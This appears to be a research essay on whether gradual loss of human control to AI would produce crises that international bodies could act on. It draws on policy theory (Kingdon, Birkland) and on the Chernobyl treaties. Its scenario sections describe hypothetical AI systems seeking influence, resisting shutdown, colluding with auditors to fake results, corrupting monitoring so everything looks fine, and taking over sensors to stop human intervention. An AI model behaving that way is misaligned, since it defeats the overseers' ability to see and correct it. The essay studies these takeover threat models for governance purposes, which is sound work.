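# Would a gradual loss of human control to AI produce crises that international bodies could act on?

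## Slow loss of human control, focusing events and policy windows

Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as artificial intelligence takes over the work those systems now need people to do. This could happen without any machine rebelling or anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the idea with the abrupt takeover that most writing on catastrophic AI risk describes.

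Governments often make new safety rules after something has gone visibly wrong. Political scientists call such an event a focusing event, and the short period in which it makes new rules possible a policy window. A gradual loss of control to AI that involved no disaster might never create a policy window. But slow processes also produce sudden disruptions, such as a market crash, a failure of shared infrastructure, or the exposure of misconduct by an AI system. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, suggests that rapid progress on global AI rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Whether a gradual loss of control would produce crises that international bodies could act on depends on how control passes to AI and on what it takes to turn a crisis into new rules.

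### How the handover would work

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states now serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and the systems also need people. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues think this need does more than deliberate steering to keep these systems serving people, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

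Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century. People therefore supply most of the economy's inputs and buy most of its output. If AI replaces their labour, wages fall, households spend less, and firms have less reason to produce what people want.

The paper compares a government that lived on taxes from AI profits to the governments of rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and answer less to their citizens because they tax them less. Such a government would also need fewer soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. In culture, ideas have needed people to carry them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, spread and consume ideas would remove that limit.

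The basic step in a gradual loss of control is delegation, in which people hand decisions and tasks over to automated systems. Nobody has to intend the overall result. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a government that holds back fears falling behind its rivals. Workers and employers stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes the workers easier to replace. One part of society, such as the state, also cannot be relied on to fix problems in another, such as the economy. If governments tax AI companies and pay everybody an income, household budgets recover, but people then depend on the state for money while the state no longer depends on them for taxes.

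Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. Under *relative* disempowerment, people may stay rich or get richer while their share of influence falls. Output grows, crime goes down and elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what the law is. Under *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to obtain necessities in an economy that looks wealthy, because AI-run activity outbids them for land, energy and raw materials. They may also live under laws that no person can follow.

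According to the paper, this process "may subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction". A strike works if the employer needs the strikers. A protest works if the state needs the protesters' cooperation, or if its police might side with them, and an election changes policy if elected people still make the decisions. Each of these tools weakens as people delegate more to AI. During the relative phase, people still have the tools but may see little reason to use them because they are prosperous. By the absolute phase, the harm is plain, but people have lost most of their leverage.

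This argument is conceptual. Kulveit and colleagues offer mechanisms and historical parallels but don't measure how much control people have already lost, and they assume that AI will outperform people at nearly all cognitive work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people could move to others. If people keep doing some large class of work, they keep some of the leverage that comes with being needed, and the process could stall well short of the absolute phase. The process also need not be smooth throughout, and other published scenarios of slow loss include a sudden break.

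### Three streams and a window

The standard account of how a crisis leads to new rules comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who published his theory in 1984. He interviewed people working on American health and transport policy to learn why the US government takes up some problems and not others. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises his answer as three streams that run through a political system at the same time, mostly independently. The problem stream contains the conditions that people have come to see as the government's responsibility. The policy stream contains proposals, which experts, officials and lobbyists have often worked out long before anyone asked for them. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood.

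A policy window is a limited period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and the political will to act are all present. Someone usually has to bring these together. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs, and much of their work is keeping a proposal ready until there is a problem they can attach it to.

A condition can enter Kingdon's problem stream through statistics, which he called indicators, through feedback on existing programmes, or through a focusing event. Kingdon thought that indicators often fail to attract attention on their own and that problems need "a little push". For example, flying is statistically safer than driving, but aviation gets the focusing events because a plane crash kills many people at one time and place, while road deaths are spread across many places and dates. Events close together also reinforce each other. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity,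 and Time* (Birkland, 2019) recounts that every mention of an air accident in Kingdon's transport interviews came in 1979, after a mid-air collision in San Diego in late 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago the next year.

Later scholars have divided the policy window in two. In the version Signé describes, an agenda window joins a problem to a proposal, and a separate decision window is then needed to adopt it. In a 2024 revision, the agenda window yields only commitments, and the real bargaining comes later. The gap between the two windows probably matters more among states than within one. Kingdon built his theory on the US Congress, which can bind a whole country by a vote. An international body generally needs the consent of governments that may have experienced the same shock very differently, and those governments can issue a joint statement of concern long before they agree on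 anything binding.

### What makes an event focus attention

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, for disasters, symbols that caught on and the personal experiences of politicians. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist, wanted a definition he could test. In *After Disaster* (1997), he studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and defined the term in several parts.

A focusing event has to be sudden, which causes alarm and leaves interested parties no time to prepare their case. It has to be relatively rare, because people get used to things that happen often. It must do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm, so a near miss can qualify. The actual or potential harm must fall on a definable area or community of interest, such as the customers of one bank. Finally, policymakers and the public must learn of it at virtually the same time, so officials cannot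 deal with it quietly first.

An event that meets all of these conditions is still only a potential focusing event. The hearings, bills and news coverage that follow show whether it focused attention, and Birkland looked for those effects over about two years. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska clearly qualified, because it ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results. By all accounts it killed nobody, and it did no visible damage, so the nuclear industry could present it to Congress as proof that its layers of safety equipment had worked. Political positions on nuclear power had also hardened well before the accident. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, concluded that most such events change what people in a policy field talk about,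 but that the effect varies a good deal with the type of event and with how the groups around it are organised.

Three Mile Island seems a closer parallel than an oil spill for many AI failures. When the damage is digital, or consists mainly of what might have happened, the company involved can argue that its safeguards worked. Attribution is also harder, because someone has to establish publicly that an AI system caused or contributed to the harm, a step that isn't needed when oil washes up on a beach.

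Birkland has since come to doubt part of his own theory. He originally held that an event brings new information about causes, which reduces ambiguity, narrows the range of solutions and helps policymakers learn how to prevent a repeat. In a 2019 conference draft labelled work in progress, he calls this picture mechanistic and "at best incomplete". He argues that more information does not necessarily reduce ambiguity, and that one more event may add little information in a field that has seen many similar ones. Participants in the debate also use the event to promote what they already wanted, so the range of explanations widens at first. In his revised view, an event may break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it is not guaranteed to change policy or to teach anyone about the "real" problem (his quotation marks).

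The attacks of 11 September 2001 are his main example. The hijackers succeeded for fairly simple reasons: they got weapons through airport screening, and the cockpit doors did not lock. Congress legislated on both, but the most immediate result was the Patriot Act, a set of criminal justice measures, many or most of which the political right had wanted for years. Major policy came before the official inquiry into causes. The commission was created more than a year after the attacks, and by the time it reported in 2004, the new Department of Homeland Security was already at work.

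The response to the Columbine school shooting in 1999 failed in a different way, because the tools available to Congress shaped it at least as much as the causes did. Americans blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and underfunded youth programmes, among other things. Congress has little direct power over schools or popular entertainment, and the gun lobby had blocked gun control, so Congress passed harsher penalties and more money for school security.

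### Why slow harms fit the definition badly

Birkland's definition of a focusing event suits earthquakes. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, examines whether it also suits a slower event, the COVID-19 pandemic. Commentators had called the pandemic a focusing event from the start, but the paper found that it met few of the criteria. Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, and American health agencies were issuing protocols in the first week of January, but heavy news coverage in the United States began only in February and March. The table compares the paper's findings with a similar assessment of the relative phase that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

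| Criterion | COVID-19, according to DeLeo and colleagues | Relative disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden and relatively rare | Rare, but not sudden | Many small steps, none of them sudden |
| Harmful, or revealing future harm | Yes | Masked by growth and better services |
| Concentrated in an area or community | No, global | No, spread across the economy, culture and the state |
| Known to officials and public together | No, officials knew first | No particular moment at which either would find out |

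COVID-19 did obvious harm, and it dominated the agenda. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of emerging diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* over 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020, and compared them with worldwide case numbers for six outbreaks or groups of outbreaks. They interpret their model as showing that a rise of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases (about 1.7 million) was associated with almost 70% more entries in the *Record* and over 300% more stories in the *Times*. These estimates rest on nine months of pandemic data, so their exact sizes are somewhat uncertain.

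Attention on that scale led to eleven federal laws between March and August 2020, one of them worth $2 trillion. Nearly all paid for relief, testing or care, or loosened the rules of existing programmes, and none aimed to prevent the next pandemic. The authors conclude that a long crisis can open several policy windows in a row and that policymakers can still learn rather little while it lasts, although they expected larger reforms once the pandemic receded.

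More broadly, they propose to stop treating indicators and events as opposites, and to sort crises by how quickly the signs accumulate and how long the effects last. COVID-19 was fast and long, while SARS in 2003 was fast and short. Gradual disempowerment would be slow and long, like avian influenza. That comparison is encouraging because policymakers evidently do not always need a shock to act. Avian influenza never infected more than 120 people in a year, but in their model a rise of about eight cases in a quarter was associated with 32% more entries in the *Congressional Record*. The threat also led policymakers to revisit emergency organisation and vaccine liability law before any pandemic had come.

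No measure of human influence is trusted and watched the way case counts were for avian influenza. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some candidates, such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can still understand it. Until somebody publishes figures like these and officials come to rely on them, policy windows will mostly have to come from shocks rather than indicators.

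Other research examines slow processes that do produce sudden shocks. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) define a creeping crisis as a threat to shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space, is foreshadowed by smaller events, gets uneven attention, and meets an inadequate response. One of their cases is organised crime in the Netherlands. Experts had warned for years about drug money and escalating violence, but politicians had not made the problem a priority. On 18 September 2019, a gunman killed the lawyer Derk Wiersum outside his home in Amsterdam. The next day politicians professed shock and called for a new approach, although the underlying threat was no larger than it had been the week before.

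A slow process can therefore produce a focusing event, but Boin and colleagues are less hopeful about what follows, for two reasons. If authorities deal effectively with a symptom, attention drifts away and the threat grows again unnoticed. And a society that depends on the source of the threat may knowingly leave it alone and treat only the outbreaks. Their examples include cheap antibiotics, big data and carbon-emitting vehicles. AI seems to belong on that list, but dependence on it also grows as people hand over more control, so reversing course becomes harder after each shock.

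An incident would probably lead to a narrow fix that prevents the same failure from recurring but leaves the underlying delegation to AI unchanged. Such a fix can be well worth having, but it can also dispel the alarm that a broader rule would have needed. A series of well-handled incidents might then leave people with less control than one badly handled incident early on. Boin and colleagues do see one advantage in creeping crises: they give authorities time to act, provided the authorities realise that time is limited.

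### What an international body needs before it can act

Some international institutions and channels have a mandate to act in emergencies, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does after a nuclear accident. They don't need all of Kingdon's streams to align again in each crisis, because governments settled part of the politics when they created them. They still need a trigger, a mandate and an instrument.

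The trigger is an event that the body's own procedures treat as an emergency. The World Health Organization (WHO) already had a category for public health emergencies, and it placed COVID-19 in that category in late January 2020, about a month after the first report from China. A market crash or a large cyberattack could also be a trigger, once someone has established AI's role in it. A slow fall in workers' share of income cannot be one unless governments have agreed beforehand on a level that counts as an emergency.

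A mandate is authority over whatever went wrong. An institution that lacks one acts only on the part of the problem within its powers, as Congress did after Columbine. Gradual disempowerment affects the economy, culture and the state, so any existing body would probably have authority over only part of it. After a crash, for example, a financial regulator might restrict trading algorithms but have no authority over the automation of work that helped bring them into use.

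To act on a crisis, an international body needs an instrument it can use at once. A Chatham House paper distinguishes treaties, which need diplomatic agreement, from institutional tools, which an organisation can deploy by itself when a crisis affects its mandate. It suggests that the UN's office for digital and emerging technologies could prepare protocols for AI incidents that cross borders, and it urges organisations to settle beforehand how they will coordinate. Kingdon's point about proposals applies here too, because the policy window is short and the protocols have to be drafted before it opens.

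Kulveit and colleagues discuss measures for limiting AI's influence that go beyond incident protocols, including compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI ownership of assets, and taxes on AI revenue that would pay for keeping people in important sectors. All of these give up some economic value, so there is always a reason to evade them, and they work poorly if only a few countries take part. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. A crisis body with its trigger, mandate and instrument in place could therefore respond well to an emergency without addressing the delegation to AI behind it.

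Four questions follow for any case, whether it concerns a reactor, a trading algorithm or an AI agent.

1. **Did the slow process produce a shock?** The shock has to come out of the process itself, and it should meet most of Birkland's criteria. An unrelated disaster in the same years does not count.
2. **Did an international rule follow?** National laws and joint declarations are weaker evidence. The policy lag, the time from the event to a rule in force, matters as well.
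3. **Did the rule touch delegation itself?** A rule that changes who decides, or how much people may hand over, does. A narrow fix does not.
4. **Did it come in time?** For gradual disempowerment, that means before the point of no return, after which people can no longer take back the control that they have handed over. Nobody knows where that point lies, and Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised among the open research questions.

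## Where shocks occur in published scenarios of slow loss of control

Nobody has yet seen a gradual loss of control to AI run its full course, so the only complete accounts are scenarios. Most were written to explain how AI could go wrong, and they mention shocks only in passing. But they differ on when something breaks, who notices and how people respond, and those details determine whether a policy window could open before the point of no return.

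### Slow decline, with or without a breakdown

Paul Christiano works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. His essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slow decline that might end in a sudden breakdown.

The decline comes from pursuing goals that are easy to measure. Machine learning improves by trial and error, which works best for such goals, so it is better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime. As companies, police forces and legislatures rely more on AI, they get better at producing the measured result, but that result becomes a worse guide to what people wanted. For a while people can correct this by choosing better measures and restricting the worst abuses. Eventually the systems become too complicated for people to reason about, and people delegate the corrections to AI as well.

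This decline need not involve a shock. Christiano thinks there may be no single moment when people come to agree that society is in trouble. In his scenario, many people sense that something is wrong and push for reform without a clear direction, while experts disagree about whether it is, because people really are getting richer. A state that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. The result closely resembles the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

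The breakdown scenario also assumes that training sometimes produces AI systems that try to gain influence. Christiano finds this very plausible, though he doesn't know how common such systems would be. At first they would be useful and seem harmless. Occasionally one would fail badly. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources and resist attempts to shut it down. Such events would meet most of Birkland's criteria for a focusing event.

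Christiano is not confident that such shocks would prompt much action. A general solution might be expensive, and nobody could say how large the overall risk was, so people may do little until a clear warning shot, meaning a harmful but survivable failure, persuades them to act. He adds that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they "may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all".

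In Christiano's scenario, dependence on automation grows until society could no longer recover if many systems failed together. He expects the final failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock pushes some AI systems into conditions that their training didn't cover, their failures make the disturbance larger, and more systems fail in turn. This version involves a lot of obvious destruction but leaves no opportunity to correct course. He also describes a quiet version, in which military leaders issue an order and their automated forces ignore it.

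The early failures depend on people using AI widely before it becomes uncontrollable. Christiano notes that if progress is fast enough, the same problems could occur inside a single AI laboratory. The public would then see few or no early failures.

### Repairs that remove the warning

In 2021 Christiano published a longer story, in which society handles AI more competently than he expected but the outcome is still worse than he expected. Several failures occur early in the story. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory's AI colludes with the auditors to report an excellent quarter with no revenue behind it. In a war game, drones let the opposing side take a city because they can corrupt the communications and make everything look fine.

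People notice all these failures and fix them in much the same way. They penalise AI advisers for any fraud that is later discovered, train on the corrected figures when someone revises an audit, and use satellites to check what is happening in the city. Then they add audits of the auditors and hundreds more cameras.

A more serious problem follows when drones can steal, kidnap and extort without being traced to an owner. Governments respond with regulations that make attacks easier to attribute and with treaties against some of the worst offences. AI systems build and run the surveillance that enforces these rules, and people's only evidence that the treaties work is that nobody is dying. The response therefore increases delegation to AI, even though it counts as a success if the test is whether a shock led to an international rule.

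Early in the story, the repairs do not yet hide the larger problem. People understand the monitoring they are building, and many are openly frightened by how fast things are moving. They could still shut down the new factories, but no country can do that alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. The repairs remove the visible harm that might otherwise have forced countries to agree on a halt.

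Later the repairs do hide the problem. Every fix has trained AI systems to ensure that no trouble ever appears in a report. That target is a good substitute for safety while people can check the reports independently, but eventually machines build the sensors, the communications and most of the factories. Watchdogs' alarms lead to real changes at first, but in time people can't tell serious warnings from bogus ones and stop reacting. In the end, AI systems take over the sensors and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, while the records still show that all is well.

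Christiano did not present this as his main forecast. He doubted that society would be so competent and united. He also thought there was a likely set of scenarios in which AI systems commit fraud and theft everywhere much earlier, until the means of correcting them collapse. Those scenarios would contain many early shocks. A less competent society may therefore get more warnings but be less able to act on them.

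### Scenarios in which the main shock comes last

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses a story about a "production web" to illustrate harm for which no single group is responsible. Companies adopt software that advises managers, and it soon does most of the managers' work. Fully automated companies can negotiate and deliver faster than their rivals, so firms that insist on keeping people either fail or automate too. Living standards rise in almost every country, and most workers who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay.

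Automated companies in mining, construction, energy, freight and manufacturing then begin to trade mainly with one another, until they can operate without outside input. At some point this web of companies turns from helpful to harmful, but so gradually that the people in the story struggle to notice it or organise against it. Governments in more cautious jurisdictions try to audit the companies but learn little, because there are no records a person could follow. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them.

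The story has no early shock, probably because the companies have reason to keep people satisfied for as long as they need them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people rely on the web for basic needs and cannot stop it. Farmland, drinking water and even oxygen begin to run out. At best, people manage a shutdown that causes decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. Any government would have a strong reason to put off a shutdown that harmful.

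Critch and Russell think regulators can act before a disaster. They point to lead in food, which harms people slowly in amounts nobody could notice in a single meal. Regulators control it through testing and record-keeping. The comparison supports acting on measurements instead of events, but it is less helpful once the regulator can no longer understand the records, as happens in Critch and Russell's story.

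The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives the triggering event a much larger role in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, caused by one extremely capable AI, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The trigger can be modest, since the damage depends mainly on how fragile society has already become.

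Her example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance is everywhere. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, already unstable markets crash, and riots break out. Errors in AI systems spread to hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

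The blackout would be hard to ignore as a focusing event, but it comes too late to serve as a warning because it begins the collapse. It also destroys the capacity for international coordination needed to act during a policy window.

Earlier in the scenario, networks of hijacked household devices attack national power grids and communications, and each attack is a little more sophisticated than the last. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the process is a zigzag, with partial recoveries along a worsening trend. An attack on a national grid could itself be a focusing event, years before the collapse. She doesn't describe what governments do after these attacks, and the scenario seems to require that they do too little.

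Kasirzadeh puts more hope in monitoring than in shocks. She proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data to detect when accumulated damage is approaching a threshold. Financial regulators track systemic risk in much the same way. An international body could use such a threshold as its trigger for action, but she leaves open where the thresholds should lie and which signals would give early warning.

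### How slow delegation could fail suddenly

In these scenarios, a few mechanisms can turn gradual change into abrupt failure. One is tight coupling, where automated systems react directly to each other's output and leave little time for a person to step in. Kasirzadeh describes two forms of it. In an error cascade, one system's mistake becomes another's input and grows as it passes from system to system. In a feedback loop, the disturbance returns to where it started and gets larger with each round.

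Systems that share a model can also fail together. Safety engineers usually rely on several layers of protection, so that one layer can catch what another misses. In a paper on alignment techniques, Dung and Mai (2025) point out that this works only to the extent that the layers fail independently. Suppose each of three safeguards fails in one emergency out of a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million emergencies. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a fault in a model all three share, they fail together about once in a thousand.

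Lost human skill makes a failure harder to reverse. Christiano observes in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it quite well, but that AI may take over this work too. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared a heavily automated economy to one with 100 billion AI employees. People in such an economy would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce could stop them from undoing the change.

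Finally, faults can accumulate unnoticed. A fault that matters only under rare conditions causes no trouble in ordinary times, so the system passes its tests and people give it more to do.

A hypothetical food supply shows how a fault in a shared model could combine with the other mechanisms.

1. Supermarkets, wholesalers and haulage firms replace their planners with AI agents that all use the same model. After a few years, hardly anyone at these firms has ordered stock or scheduled a lorry by hand.
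2. The model has a fault. When deliveries from several ports fall at once, it treats the drop as a sign of weak demand. Several ports almost never close together, so the agents perform well and pass every audit.
3. The firms add software to check the agents' decisions, but it uses the same model and has the same fault.
4. A storm closes several ports for two days. The supermarkets' agents cut their orders, the wholesalers' agents take this as further evidence of weak demand and cut theirs, and the haulage agents send the lorries elsewhere.
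5. Managers see the shelves emptying and work out what has gone wrong, but they have no planners to take over. A two-day storm causes weeks of shortages.

The consequences depend heavily on when the storm arrives. If it comes in the second year, when most firms still employ planners, a few shops run short and everyone learns about the fault with little harm done. If it comes ten years later, it causes a national emergency. Delegation should therefore produce shocks early if the conditions that expose its faults are common, and late if they are rare. Frequent small failures would also lead engineers to fix the common faults first, so the remaining faults would tend to be ones that only a rare event reveals.

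A government that investigated the shortages could order firms to correct the fault, to use different models, or to keep enough trained planners to run the system by hand. Correcting the fault would solve only that problem, and using different models would make a repeat less likely, but neither would reduce the number of decisions left to AI. Keeping planners would limit delegation, but firms would have to go on paying for them in years without a storm.

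### Resistance as a source of shocks

The shocks described so far come from machines or from events that expose their faults, but people could also cause shocks by resisting. Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) that gradual scenarios leave this out. He focuses on Kasirzadeh and on Kulveit and colleagues, and objects that all the feedback in their accounts makes matters worse. In his view, they treat society as an onlooker and include almost no forces that would slow the process, such as organised opposition.

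Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the rural Swing Riots of the early 1830s. More recent examples include hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to corrupt training data, and the Hollywood writers' demands for rules on AI in 2023. He expects resistance to grow, partly because AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier displaced workers were. Opposition doesn't depend on AI reaching a particular level of capability. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social development that is caused by people expecting a technological singularity and is powerful enough to redirect AI development, deployment or governance.

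This criticism is partly right. Kasirzadeh's scenario does include protests, riots and wars, but they come after the blackout and only speed up the collapse. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss resistance, but argue that it weakens as employers and states stop needing people. Their argument seems strong for the later stages but weaker for the early ones, when strikers still have leverage. Christiano, whose essay Jedlička does not examine, allows for popular reform movements and for states that slow down, but expects them to fail.

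Resistance would be an unusually useful kind of shock in that it raises the question of delegation directly. A strike over automation is about who does the work, whereas people can respond to a software failure by repairing the software. Resistance may also be easier to attribute to AI. Jedlička notes that if companies lay off workers, the real cause matters less politically than what the public blames.

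However, his historical examples are better evidence that shocks occur than that they change anything. He acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that a government that suppresses an uprising may end up stronger. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, China and Europe. Unrest might therefore break out in one country while its rivals remain calm. Governments also tend to regard riots and strikes as domestic matters, so an international body might have no mandate to act on even a serious crisis.

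Jedlička does not predict when unrest would break out. He thinks events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before it does, with little warning. Resistance could therefore cause an early shock in these scenarios, but that shock might not come before the point of no return.

### When the ability to respond goes first

A shock is useful only if people can still respond to it. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue in *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* that people may fail to stop a threat even once it is severe, because some threats weaken the ability to deal with them. For example, criminal groups taking over a city intimidate witnesses and corrupt the police, which makes further takeover easier.

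They divide the ability to respond into three capacities, and losing each would affect the response to a shock differently. If people lose the capacity to reason about the problem, they may miss the shock or misread it, as in Christiano's 2021 story. Losing the capacity to coordinate is the most direct threat to an international response, because people may understand the shock and still fail to act together. If they lose the capacity to implement decisions, they may agree on a rule that they cannot enforce, as at the end of the production web story, where people know what is wrong but cannot stop it.

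*Disempowerment spirals* also describes a critical threshold, after which people can no longer bring the problem under control without outside help. It places this threshold well before the worst outcome, while people still have considerable power. A shock could therefore come too late for people to regain control on their own, even if governments, courts and elections all still appear to work.

Its example of HIV also suggests that officials might respond to a crisis without ever connecting it to AI. HIV destroys the immune system, but patients often die of an infection that a healthy body would have survived. Likewise, the visible crisis in a society weakened by delegating to AI might be a pandemic or a financial panic that the society would once have handled.

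The paper recommends noticing and containing small problems quickly. This conflicts with Christiano's concern that people who stop small failures early will get no medium-sized warnings. The conflict is less severe if whoever contains a failure also publishes what happened, because a near miss can count as a focusing event. But near misses are easy to play down, as the nuclear industry showed after Three Mile Island. And letting small failures grow to get a useful warning would be reckless if nobody knows where the threshold lies.

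### Which scenarios predict early shocks

All of these accounts are arguments about what could happen, not observations. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to test her hypothesis with simulations, but her paper doesn't include any, and the "disempowerment spirals" post includes a disclaimer that it has no tight argument. The accounts also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. For example, Christiano has said that a similar piece by Critch reminded him to publish his 2021 story. The table sorts the accounts by whether their shocks come while people could still take back control. The division is approximate because no account specifies exactly when the point of no return occurs.

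| Account | Shocks while recovery is possible | Shocks after that |
|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, slow decline | None | None |
| *What failure looks like*, sudden breakdown | Isolated AI failures, perhaps all small | Many automated systems fail together |
| Christiano's 2021 story | Fraud, a failed war game, untraceable drones | None that appears in any record |
| Critch and Russell | None | Resources run out, or a shutdown causes hardship |
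| Kasirzadeh | Cyberattacks of growing sophistication | Blackouts on three continents, then collapse |
| Jedlička | Possible unrest, at an unpredictable time | Possible unrest |

Early shocks are fairly common in these scenarios, although the production web and Christiano's slow decline have none. Most of the early shocks are technical failures that people could repair without taking back any decisions from AI. They might well open a policy window, but the easiest response would be a narrow fix. Shocks large enough to make people question delegation itself mostly come after delegation can no longer be reversed. The main exception is resistance to automation, which could make delegation a political issue while people still have the power to limit it.

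## Chernobyl, 1986: a window used by an existing international body

Most evidence of how governments respond to real shocks has to come from other fields. Chatham House cites the Chernobyl disaster as a precedent for making AI rules after a crisis. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Five months later, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two treaties in response. Governments had founded the agency in 1957 to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy and to detect any diversion of nuclear material to unauthorised purposes.

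### From the explosion to two treaties

The Soviet government did not disclose the accident for nearly three days, and other countries learned of it from their own instruments. On 28 April, the morning shift at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant measured rising radioactivity on staff passing through a detector (Jensen and Lindhe, *Monitoring the fallout*). Nobody could identify the source, and according to the Kyiv Post's *The discovery*, managers sent about 800 people away from the plant. Sweden's radiation protection institute heard about the readings at around 10 am, and a task force was meeting there half an hour later (SSI, *Chernobyl*, 1986). High readings then came in from other parts of Sweden and from Finland, and weather data showed that the wind had carried the material from the east.

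According to Time, the Soviet authorities denied for six hours that anything had happened. At 9 pm, a Moscow newsreader read a four-sentence statement admitting that an accident had damaged a reactor. That day, the White House told reporters that the United States had apparently received no notice through diplomatic channels (UPI, 1986).

Outside the Soviet Union, these events fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event unusually well, since officials and the public learned of the accident within hours of each other. The shock also came out of a longer buildup of reactors and safety problems. The US General Accounting Office's *International Response to Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns* (1985) counted 306 nuclear power plants in 25 countries in mid-1984 and 224 more under construction or on order. It also listed 151 significant or potentially significant safety problems at foreign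 reactors since 1971, and noted that the extent of such problems was not generally known.

The table shows what followed. Most of the dates come from the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), which is the drafters' report to the agency's members, and from Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* (1987), an overview the agency published.

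| Date | Step | Time since the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 1986 | The IAEA's Board of Governors calls for experts to draft two agreements | 25 days |
| 21 July to 15 August 1986 | Experts from 62 states draft both texts in Vienna | 86 to 111 days |
| 26 September 1986 | The IAEA's General Conference adopts both conventions, and 50 states sign at once | 153 days |
| 27 October 1986 | The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident enters into force | 184 days |
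| 26 February 1987 | The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency enters into force | 306 days |
| 1994 | Governments adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety | About 8 years |

The policy lag for the first treaty was therefore six months. That figure slightly overstates how quickly governments acted, because the notification convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and three consented on the day it was adopted. But drafting and adoption were also fast by the standards of nuclear diplomacy. In 1975, governments recognised the possibility of a treaty on protecting nuclear material in transit. According to Watanabe, they adopted it in 1979, and it entered into force only in February 1987.

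### Texts drafted before the accident

Having a standing body saved time because governments didn't have to decide where to meet or who could call a meeting. The IAEA's Board could convene experts on its own authority and request a special session of the whole membership. The agency's rules set a 90-day deadline for such a session. The Chernobyl session opened slightly late, and its agenda included suspending the rule (IAEA, 1986).

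The drafters could also draw on much earlier work. The IAEA had maintained a plan for arranging emergency help since 1959, and in 1967 it circulated model agreements that neighbouring countries could adapt. In 1981 the United States began to press for a binding treaty on assistance after nuclear accidents, but some European governments doubted that one was needed. Experts from 31 member states met in June 1982 and accepted the substance of the American proposals, but recommended a non-binding document because a treaty could take a long time. The IAEA published guidelines on assistance in January 1984.

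A second set, the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), dealt with warning other countries. Experts from 19 states, including the Soviet Union, wrote it in May 1984. When the Board called for treaties two years later, it asked the drafters to consider both sets, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1986).

| Subject | Guidelines of January 1985 | Convention of September 1986 |
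|---|---|---|
| Accidents to report | Releases that have crossed or might cross a border and could be "of radiological safety significance" | Almost the same threshold, in almost the same words |
| Who receives the warning | Neighbouring states that have agreed to exchange warnings | Any state that is or may be affected, and the IAEA |
| Contents of the warning | The facility, time and nature of the accident, details of the release, weather, and protective measures | The same, plus the known or assumed cause and the release's predicted behaviour |
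| Contact points | Available 24 hours a day | Available continuously, with a list kept by the IAEA |
| Legal force | Recommendation | Obligation |

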